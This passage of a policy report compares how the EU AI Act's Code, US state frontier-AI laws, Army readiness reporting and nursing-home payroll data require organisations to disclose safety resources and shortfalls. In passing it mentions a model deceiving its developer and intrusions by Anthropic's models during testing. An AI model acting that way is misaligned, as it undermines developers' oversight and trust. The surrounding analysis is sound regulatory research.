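Companies had lobbied against several of these proposals. One submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, names no author, but its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) shows that Microsoft Deutschland sent it to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025. Microsoft argued that fixed percentages of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating their tests. This is a reasonable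 objection to a target but a weaker one to a reporting duty, because a company could report fewer hours and explain that it had automated the work.

Microsoft also objected to six-monthly reports on whether companies' Frameworks were adequate and being followed. It said these would divert safety engineers and researchers into "redundant documentation", and asked for updates only when a model's risk changed substantially. It didn't estimate the time involved, but the burden would be greater for a smaller team. If each report took two people four weeks, two reports a year would take 16 person-weeks, which is about 1.5% of a 20-person team's year and nearly 8% of a four-person team's.

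The final Code partly matches Microsoft's position. Signatories assess their Frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if a problem arises. They still update the Model Reports of their most capable models every six months, but can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. Much of the resource information should also take little effort to collect, because developers already track their compute. Working out what each test needed would take more, but the Code doesn't require it.

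Other industry groups made similar complaints about paperwork. Twelve digital associations called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final text as simpler, but said its testing duties were extensive and vaguely worded. Microsoft's request for fewer prescriptions conflicts with Bitkom's complaint about vagueness, because when drafters remove a number they tend to replace it with a word such as "adequate", which leaves companies unsure what they have to do.

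### How much time and access outsiders need

Microsoft's remaining objection was to the second draft's plan to give external evaluators time, engineering support, compute budgets and extensive access to models. Microsoft said this went far beyond "still-evolving norms", under which companies gave a few selected assessors access with strict security rules. It proposed letting companies also rely on outside research after release and on rewards for people who report flaws.

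*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why checks after release can't replace earlier testing. Outsiders who have only the commercial version face safeguards that hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests for a reliable result. If they find a dangerous ability, the public already has access to it.

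The same researchers divide access into three levels, each with a matching amount of information about the model:

- With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They suggest this for minor updates and low-risk models.
- "Grey-box" access adds some internal data and the ability to fine-tune the model. They suggest it for significant jumps in capability.
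- "White-box" access opens the model's internal workings in full. They suggest it for step changes in capability, or when a release decision depends on the result.

They believe that all three levels could count as "appropriate" under the Code, depending on whether a company follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The AI Office could use these levels to make Model Reports more comparable. It would learn much more from "grey-box access for 15 business days" than from "adequate access".

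Charnock and colleagues found that companies often gave external evaluators well under 20 business days. The researchers treat that period as a requirement, although the Code gives it only as an example. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The researchers argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail. METR's time-horizon measurement can take much of that time even though the tasks already exist.

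The researchers accept part of Microsoft's case. Longer evaluations take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise them and set up security, and some companies lack people with the right experience. The model may also change so much during a four-week test that the evaluators assess something different from what the company releases. The researchers suggest that standard terms and a dedicated liaison would reduce the work for developers. They base their conclusions on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not run an experiment comparing what similar evaluators found in one week and in four, so the case for 20 days in particular rests on judgement.

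Industry norms have also changed since Microsoft wrote its submission. OpenAI agreed to host Apollo's staff for four months, far longer than the Code's four weeks. At least one large developer therefore considers long access feasible, although a smaller company might struggle to host such a team.

### The Commission's powers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Models on the market before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mondaq gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with revenue above €500 million, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be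 fined up to €600 million.

The Commission might find it hard to fine a company for under-resourcing its tests. The Code is voluntary, so a company that does not follow it can argue that it complied with Article 55 in another way. The Commission would then have to show that the testing itself was too weak to meet the Act's requirements, with no figure for compute or staffing to measure it against.

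Information requests look more useful for finding shortfalls, if the AI Office has the staff to study the answers. The office could ask a developer for its evaluators' original requests for time, chips and people, with the dates and the managers' replies. A company that rations compute through internal requests, as OpenAI does, should have these records whether or not it signed the Code.

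## American laws on frontier AI reporting

The United States nearly adopted a federal reporting duty for frontier developers in 2024, but it lapsed before the rules were final. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which rely on published safety policies, confidential reports and, in Illinois, annual audits. None explicitly requires a developer to report its safety staff, evaluation capacity or safety compute, or a shortfall in any of them. Some of the existing reports could include that information, and New York might be able to require part of it without a new statute.

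### The federal rule that lapsed

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Companies would report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The main threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations of training compute.

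In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule mentioned safety staff or evaluation capacity. But the order required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The government would therefore have had an independent total for checking what share of its computing power a developer devoted to safety. Nobody outside OpenAI had such a total when the company promised its 20%. The proposed rule would also have let the bureau ask for "other information" on the safety and reliability of models, which might have included who had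 done the red-teaming and for how long.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. He could not have revoked an act of Congress on his own.

### Three similar state laws

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor to the state's current law and convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, followed in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that mostly follows California's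 wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026.

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the table, the details for Illinois come from the text the state Senate passed and from the National Law Review's summary of the signed act. New York's penalties come from a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

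| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with a yearly review | Yes, "in detail", with a yearly review | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Confidential report on risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
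| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Explicit duty to report safety resources | No | None in the transparency or reporting sections | No |

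The revenue test excludes some companies that a regulator might worry about. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little could train a model above the compute threshold without having to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries. In California it would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

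### How close the laws come to safety resources

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, uses third parties and secures its models. The topic closest to resources is "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries out its processes, which a developer could cover by naming a committee without giving it any staff. When a developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. This might mean reporting the hours and chips the evaluators used, or only that two firms tested the model.

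The only report the act requires on computing power and skilled workers covers the state's resources, not those of AI developers. If the legislature funds the work, a consortium will plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute and analyse California's existing platforms and technology workforce.

New York's framework covers the same ten topics as California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two frameworks identical, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for developers' staff, says New York's must be more detailed. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. New York therefore has a better argument for demanding numbers.

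Kodama and Chen also compare SB 53 with the EU Code, and list only European provisions under "model evaluation standards". California lets developers decide what resources evaluators get, but if a company promises specific resources in its framework, SB 53 makes the promise binding. If OpenAI had put its 20% pledge in a framework under SB 53, the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it, but would first have had to establish what the 20% referred to. A company can avoid the risk of such a lawsuit by making no specific promises.

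Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. A critical safety incident must involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. On the published facts, the intrusions by Anthropic's models probably would not have met this definition, and the company's loss of testing capacity certainly would not have.

### Whistleblowers

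An employee who knows about a shortfall might report it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who used it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter.

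But the act doesn't protect employees for reporting a shortage of testers on its own. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. An evaluator who requested 40,000 chip-hours and got 15,000 might not be able to show either. The case would be much stronger if the company had promised the larger amount in its framework, or had told the public that its testing was fully resourced.

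The clause also omits some of the people most likely to know of a danger. Late changes to the bill removed contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis, so the clause would not cover staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular, which ran the environment in Anthropic's incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The criticism is fair for contractors, but Kodama and Chen point out that California's general labour law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53. That law would protect an engineer on a product team, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

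Illinois has a similar clause for covered employees. New York's act has none, so workers there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Adding a resource report to what exists

The obvious place to start is the quarterly summary that large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services, which covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. For each assessment, developers could add the tests they planned and completed, the staff time and chip-hours the testers requested and received, and the reasons for any differences. Under the current rule, a developer that can't finish many assessments may have less to summarise, and the office could mistake a short summary for a sign of low risk.

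California would need a new statute to require this reporting. SB 53 lets the office make rules only to designate federal standards that companies can follow for incident reporting instead of the state's. The office could put an optional question about resources on its submission form, but it couldn't penalise a company for leaving it blank. The Department of Technology will recommend updates to the act each year, but only to the definitions of who and what it covers.

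An amendment would also have to cover more than internal use. The same evaluators often test models for both internal use and release, so a report on internal use alone could suggest that a developer has enough staff when it doesn't. For example, a developer with 260 person-weeks of evaluator time a quarter that spends 100 on internal-use assessments would appear to have 160 to spare, but if its product releases need 200, it is 40 short.

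New York could probably require some of this reporting through rulemaking. The amended act sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance publisher's guide, says the office can adopt rules as needed to implement the act. The office could reasonably require the "summary" of an assessment to state how much testing was done, since readers can't judge a result without knowing that. It could also require a "detailed" account of internal governance to include the number of people assigned to it.

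A separate report on all safety resources would be riskier to create by rule. New York's courts have struck down regulations in which an agency settled policy questions that the legislature had left open, such as the smoking restrictions in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A developer could argue that the legislature chose which reports to require and that this wasn't one of them. But from 2028 the office will publish its own annual report, which must recommend any changes it wants to the act and can cover anything it considers relevant to safety. It could use the first one to ask for the power to require a report on safety resources.

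Under Illinois's annual audit, an outsider with access to the company's records could check a resource report, a safeguard the other states lack. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor's report describes any material departures from the act's requirements and the reasons for them. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the company has "empowered" the senior staff responsible for compliance.

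An auditor could interpret that last item to include budgets, because an executive who can't get chips or testers has little power. But another auditor could check only job titles and reporting lines. Professional auditing standards might eventually settle the question, since the Senate's text requires auditors to follow them. The legislature could settle it more reliably by adding safety resources to the list of what an audit report must contain.

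It would also need to change what the regulator sees. Under the Senate's text, the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and any copies that officials request are subject to the same redactions. A company could therefore black out its staffing and compute figures as trade secrets, which would keep the regulator from seeing a shortfall.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in Illinois before they can operate a frontier model there. According to the National Law Review, the statement covers corporate identity, business locations, ownership and contacts. The agency prescribes the form and could try to add a line for safety staff, but a court might not accept that a registration form could become an annual account of evaluation capacity.

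An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final act dropped this requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors. These auditors could check a resource report if the state ever required one.

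### Proposals in 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be, will shape its oversight for years. They want the state to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. The level of detail matters for safety resources because if a framework commits a company to staff and testing time, a shortfall would be a violation. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.

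Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations for much stricter rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Mandatory testing at every stage would increase demand for evaluators, who are already scarce. The state would then have more need to know how many evaluators there are, but the published outline doesn't include a report on their numbers.

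At the federal level, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would help a regulator judge whether safety staff and compute had kept up with the pace of research. The group had already argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone was insufficient.

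The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would create a Department of Energy testing programme that developers would have to join before deploying an advanced system. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, along with detailed information about its training. The list doesn't mention the developer's own testing staff. A government that tests models itself has less need to know how well the developer can test them, but it would still depend on the developer to monitor the model between tests.

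The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee would be a sensible place to send a resource report, but no regulator could insist on seeing it. If a company stopped producing the report, the government could only send a letter, as senators did to OpenAI in 2024.

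### Objections and replies

The most practical worry is that reporting could expose trade secrets. The states already allow companies to redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and they keep the internal-use summaries out of public view. California limits access to officials with a specific need to know. A regulator also wouldn't need much of the sensitive detail, such as the design of the model being tested. It would need only the total hours evaluators worked and the tests they missed. These safeguards wouldn't help if someone hacked the regulator, so the state would have to pay for better security before it collected the figures.

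Confidentiality also depends on how a legislature drafts the duty. Each state exempts particular documents from public-records requests, and a new type of report wouldn't automatically be exempt. California exempts incident reports, reports on risk from internal use and covered employees' disclosures. Resource figures inside a quarterly summary would probably be exempt, but a separate annual report would need its own exemption. Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers when the state holds them. Even if the regulator published only industry totals, as the states plan to do for incidents, rivals might be able to work out one company's figures because there are so few large developers. The regulator might have to publish ranges instead.

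The constitutional objection is harder to answer. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and give them to the attorney general on request. Although the state pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, the court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, largely because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and reduce children's exposure to it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosure unconstitutionally, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

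A resource report would be easier to defend than the reports in that case, because the numbers of evaluators and chip-hours are facts unrelated to what the public may read. Courts have been more tolerant of rules requiring factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures, although they developed that test mainly for advertising and might not extend it to reports for a regulator. The hardest part to defend would be requiring a company to report its judgement that its own testing was inadequate. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring existing records instead, such as the evaluators' original requests.

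Companies also object to satisfying several states at once. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the laws as an emerging patchwork. Lawyers at another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, consider the three state laws similar enough to have created a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The second view is more convincing for the existing duties, since a company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the laws for the free-market think tank AEI, also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

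Resource reports could bring back the patchwork problem because their figures depend heavily on definitions. Suppose a company uses 300 units of compute in total, 100 for research and 6 for safety work. One state might ask for safety compute as a share of research compute, which is 6%, while another might ask for it as a share of total compute, which is 2%. Both figures would be correct, but the company would have to prepare two reports and explain the difference.

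The states could avoid this by agreeing on one form and accepting each other's filings. They already let companies meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard once state officials designate it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act lets its office send internal-use summaries to other government bodies and exempts what it sends from New York's records law. But California's exemption covers reports that developers submit under California's act, so it might not protect a copy sent from New York.

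## Military units that rate their own readiness

None of the state AI laws makes a developer compare its safety resources with a stated requirement. US Army units make that kind of comparison every month. Each unit rates its personnel, the equipment it has, the condition of that equipment and its training. The overall rating is the lowest of the four unless the commander changes it.

### From four ratings to one

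The calculation appears in the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010). The Army replaced that edition in 2022, so current thresholds may differ. A unit measures itself against an official document that lists the soldiers and equipment a unit of its type needs. Commanders can't rewrite this document, so they can't improve a rating by claiming to need less.

For personnel, the unit calculates what share of the required soldiers is available, what share is both available and qualified for the position, and how well it has filled its senior ranks. The lowest of these results becomes the personnel rating. Equipment counts as on hand if the unit has it or can get it within 72 hours, even if it doesn't work. The unit rates working order separately. For training, the commander judges each essential task as trained (3 points), needing practice (2) or untrained (1),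 and the score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. If any task is untrained, the training rating can be no better than level 3.

| Level | Soldiers available | Available and qualified | Equipment on hand | Equipment working | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 90–100% | 85–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 85% or more |
| 2 | 80–89% | 75–84% | 80–89% | 70–89% | 70–84% |
| 3 | 70–79% | 65–74% | 65–79% (60–79% for some equipment) | 60–69% | 55–69% |
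| 4 | Below 70% | Below 65% | Below 65% (or 60%) | Below 60% | Below 55% |

Consider a hypothetical tank battalion that needs 500 soldiers and 30 tanks and has six essential tasks.

| Area | What the battalion has | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 460 soldiers available (92%), 400 of them qualified (80%), senior ranks at level 2 | 2 |
| Equipment on hand | 29 tanks (97%), and at least 90% of everything else | 1 |
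| Equipment condition | 85% of all equipment working, but only 19 of the 29 tanks (66%) | 3 |
| Training | Four tasks trained and two needing practice: 16 points out of 18 (89%) | 1 |

The condition rating is 3 because the Army rates a unit's most important equipment separately and uses the lowest result. The battalion's overall rating is therefore also 3, which means it can carry out many but not all of its functions. Averaging the four ratings would have given 1.75 and hidden that a third of the tanks don't work. Repairing two more tanks would raise the overall rating to 2, but adding another 40 soldiers wouldn't change it. Using the lowest rating makes sense for resources that can't replace each other, such as soldiers and tanks, or an AI developer's evaluators and secure test environments.

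But the overall rating also leaves a lot out. A battalion at level 3 in all four areas would get the same rating as this one, despite having far more to fix. The bands are also wide, so a unit's strength could fall from 79% to 70% without changing its rating. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised this problem in *Military Readiness* (2003), reporting that the Defense Department often did not give the precise measurements to anyone outside it.

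The commander can't change the four individual ratings, but can raise or lower the overall rating if another level describes the unit better. A battalion commander can change it by one level without approval. A change of two levels needs approval from a colonel or an equivalent civilian higher up, and the report has to include an explanation. Only Army headquarters can approve a change of three levels.

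### Judging the mission as well as the resources

A unit can have every resource on its list and still be unable to carry out its current mission. In 1999 Congress told the Defense Department to create a comprehensive readiness system with timely, objective and accurate data. The department responded with the Defense Readiness Reporting System. GAO (2009) found that the department had committed about $96.5 million to the system through fiscal 2008 and had put some of its planned capabilities into use.

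In the new system, commanders rate whether their unit can perform each essential task by answering "Yes", "Qualified Yes" or "No". They weigh the unit's resources and recent performance themselves, without a formula. If a lack of resources makes a task impossible, the answer must be "No", however well the unit has trained for it. A commander who rates the unit at level 4 but says it can still do its job must explain how.

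Army units also rate their manning and equipment for their current assignment. If the hypothetical tank battalion went to fight wildfires, its broken tanks would hardly matter. It could report level 3 for the role the Army designed it for and a better level for firefighting.

Resources can improve without a matching improvement in capability. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a 2021 GAO report that tracked both across 19 mission areas from fiscal 2017 to 2019. Resource readiness improved in ten areas, but readiness to carry out the mission improved in only five, all on land. In at least five areas, the military had more of its required resources but did not report that it could do more. The missions may have become harder, the lists of requirements may have missed something, or commanders may have become more cautious. Someone who saw only the resource figures would have concluded that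 readiness was recovering across much of the force.

### Errors in the data

Until 2006, Army units entered their own figures for all four areas. Since then, the Army's software has taken the figures from its official record systems, according to *Readiness Displayed* (2022), an article on the military leadership site From the Green Notebook. Personnel and equipment ratings now follow standard formulas, while training ratings still depend on the commander's judgement.

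This didn't remove all the errors. In a 2011 review, GAO found that Army and Marine Corps quality checks had missed some inconsistencies in readiness reports, and that the software still let units submit inconsistent data. An audit of Marine aviation, covered by Defense Daily, found that squadrons generally overstated their aircraft by one to three, and three would be a quarter of a 12-aircraft squadron. Four squadron commanders also misreported whether their unit had the right equipment for its mission.

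Accurate figures can still be hard to use. In 2013 GAO criticised the Marine Corps and Air Force for telling Congress what share of their equipment was fit for missions but not what share they were aiming for. Without the goal, Congress could not tell whether a rate of 70%, for example, was a shortfall.

### Pressure to report too much or too little

An earlier U.S. Army regulation told commanders to "neither mask nor exaggerate readiness deficiencies". They had reasons to do both, because the Army used the reports to plan operations and manage resources. Reporting problems may make a commander look like a poor leader, but it may also get the unit spare parts sooner. The Army tried to reduce the worry about looking bad by stating that the report was not a "report card" and that nobody should use it to compare commanders.

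Interviews with officers suggest that the worry persisted. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, retired Army officers who taught at the Army War College, describe discussions with "scores" of officers, from captains at training bases to Pentagon staff and former brigade commanders. Most at first denied ever giving a false report, but after about 20 minutes they started to describe how they did it.

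One captain reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move. The 2010 regulation sets 90% as the threshold for the top condition rating. Taking the figure from official maintenance records wouldn't necessarily expose the false report, since someone in the unit may have recorded the vehicles as working there too.

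Other officers described understating what they had. One said his unit listed shortages of everything when it arrived in a war zone, so that the Army would replace equipment the unit had never lost. The Americans also rated the readiness of the foreign forces they worked with. A colonel said these ratings dropped when a new American unit arrived and rose as it prepared to leave. A low rating at the start could help a commander's career as much as a high one at the end, because the increase looked like progress.

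Wong and Gerras blame much of the dishonesty on impossible demands. They cite a 2002 Army War College study in which company commanders had 256 training days for 297 days of mandatory training. Officers felt unable to admit that they had skipped some of it. An officer who honestly reported 85% completion would stand out as a failure among colleagues who all claimed 100%. The people receiving the reports often knew the figures were wrong, and several Pentagon staff officers said so.

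The interviews are good evidence of how and why officers misreport, but they can't show how often it happens. Wong and Gerras didn't give an exact number of participants or compare what officers said with unit records. They gave examples involving training paperwork, vehicles, property and reports from combat zones, but they didn't test whether units' overall readiness ratings were accurate.

They recommend cutting the number of requirements and accepting honest reports of less than full compliance. They also want the Army to use sampling or audits for minor matters instead of asking officers to sign for them. They argue that officers who sign enough trivial forms stop treating a signature as a matter of honour. The same could happen with any attestation people have to sign too often.

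### The Navy's expired certifications

Between January and August 2017 the US Navy had four serious accidents at sea, in which 17 sailors died. Three of the four involved ships based in Japan, including the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, which both collided with merchant ships.

*Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017) presented GAO's findings to the Senate in September 2017, based on the Navy's own readiness, training and maintenance data and interviews with its officials. In January 2015, 7% of the warfare certifications held by crews of Japan-based cruisers and destroyers had expired. By June 2017, 37% had expired, over two-thirds of them at least five months earlier.

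CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reported that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten, and that the Navy objected to the findings. An expired certification means that the Navy had not recently confirmed a crew's skill, but it doesn't prove that the crew had lost the skill or that this caused a collision.

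The lapses resulted from the Navy's planned schedules, which gave cruisers and destroyers based in the United States 26% of their time for training and those based in Japan none. Crews in Japan had to train at sea or in the short gaps between voyages. Yet the Navy's manual said that ships based overseas should keep their training at the highest level because they had to be ready at all times.

The main problem here was that the Navy kept sending the ships out despite a known shortage of training time, not that it reported dishonestly. GAO had pointed out the shortage in May 2015 and recommended a sustainable schedule. The Defense Department agreed, and said that year that it had drawn one up. In August 2017, after the Fitzgerald's collision, Navy officials told GAO that the new schedule for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review.

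After the accidents, the head of the Navy ordered all fleets to pause operations, and his deputy ordered a comprehensive review. At the time of the hearing, the department had implemented only one of the 14 recommendations GAO had made in earlier work on these problems. A firm rule keeping each ship in port until its crew renewed its seamanship certification would have forced the Navy to find training time or accept fewer patrols.

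### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Well-known shortfalls remain common. *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds* (Minadeo and Wilson, 2025) describes a review of 18 types of vehicle, 11 from the Army and seven from the Marine Corps. None of the Army's vehicles met its mission-capability goal in fiscal 2024. In March 2026, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that military readiness had declined over two decades (*Military Readiness*, 2026). The Defense Department still had to act on more than 150 of GAO's nearly 200 recommendations.

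Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had implemented 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made since 2014 on keeping the F-35 fighter running. GAO now wants the Pentagon to reconsider how it pays contractors, possibly by adding penalties for poor performance.

These findings are about readiness, so they don't show whether the problems with honest reporting that Wong and Gerras described have improved. They do show that bad news can reach Congress and the department. The Army measured its vehicles against its own goal, and they did badly. Congress and the department then had a clear account of the shortfall, but much of the work to fix it remained undone.

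### Setting the requirement and overriding the result

A percentage of a requirement is misleading if the requirement is wrong, as the Navy's was. In the early 2000s, the Navy reduced its crews to save money, without analysis to support the cuts, according to Pendleton. It later reversed some of the cuts but kept calculating crew sizes from a standard workweek that understated how long sailors worked and left out their work in port. Some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week.

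Suppose a ship's work takes 250 sailors, but the Navy's formula puts the requirement at 200. With a crew of 190, the ship would meet 95% of the requirement but have only 76% of the sailors it needs. The captain could report the figures honestly and still give false reassurance. Having someone else set the requirement stops the reporter from setting it low, but that person may also want to save money. The hours people actually work are a useful check on the requirement, whoever sets it.

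Overrides are useful because a formula will always miss something. Staff turnover, for example, doesn't affect an Army unit's personnel rating, so a commander who has just lost many experienced soldiers may have good reason to lower the overall rating. A commander may also have good reason to raise it if parts for the unit's broken tanks will arrive tomorrow. Senior officers can see the four original ratings and ask why the commander changed the overall rating.

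The Army has less protection against generous judgements within the training rating. If the hypothetical battalion had four trained tasks, one that needed practice and one untrained, it would score 15 points out of 18, or 83%, and the untrained task would keep its rating at 3. If the commander decided that the untrained task only needed practice, the score would rise to 89% and the rating would improve from 3 to 1. The regulation requires a colonel's approval to raise the overall rating by two levels, but not to make this change. Senior officers would see no sign of an override, because the commander would only have judged one task differently.

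Outsiders also have difficulty learning how often commanders override their ratings, or how often they turn out to be right. The public version of GAO's 2021 report left out much of the data that Congress received. The Marine Corps has at least one internal check. Under Semper Admin Portal's *Commanders Readiness Handbook*, a departing commander has to explain the current ratings and any overrides to the next one. The new commander has good reason to question an overly generous rating, since anyone who accepts it may be blamed later when the unit falls short.

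## Nursing homes and the move from self-reported to payroll-based staffing data

The US government made a similar change for nursing homes about a decade after the Army began taking unit figures from official records. The homes had been reporting their own staffing on a form. The Payroll-Based Journal replaced that form and collects hours that an auditor can check against pay records. Journalists and researchers have since compared the two sets of figures.

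### The old form

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. According to Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025), these programmes are the main payers for three-quarters of nursing-home residents, so the homes have a strong reason to follow the agency's rules. State inspectors visit each home about once a year for the agency.

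*Care Center Staffing Ratings Under Scrutiny* (Boyne, 2018) explains that nursing homes used to submit their staffing figures annually on Form CMS-671. The figures covered the two weeks before an inspection. From 2008, CMS used them to give each home a public staffing rating of one to five stars, which families could look up when choosing a home.

A home could improve its rating by bringing in more staff for those two weeks. Inspections were supposed to be a surprise, but each had to take place within 15 months of the last, so managers could make a good guess at when the next would come. A home could also overstate its staffing on the forms, because CMS rarely audited them.

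### How the Payroll-Based Journal works

Congress ordered a replacement for self-reported staffing data in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010. CMS's *Implementation of Section 6106 of the Affordable Care Act* (2015) explains that homes must report direct-care staffing from "payroll and other verifiable and auditable data" in a uniform format. The funding came from a separate act in 2014, according to CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)*. CMS issued the final rule in 2015, started collecting data in 2016 and began using the data in its star ratings in April 2018, eight years after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act.

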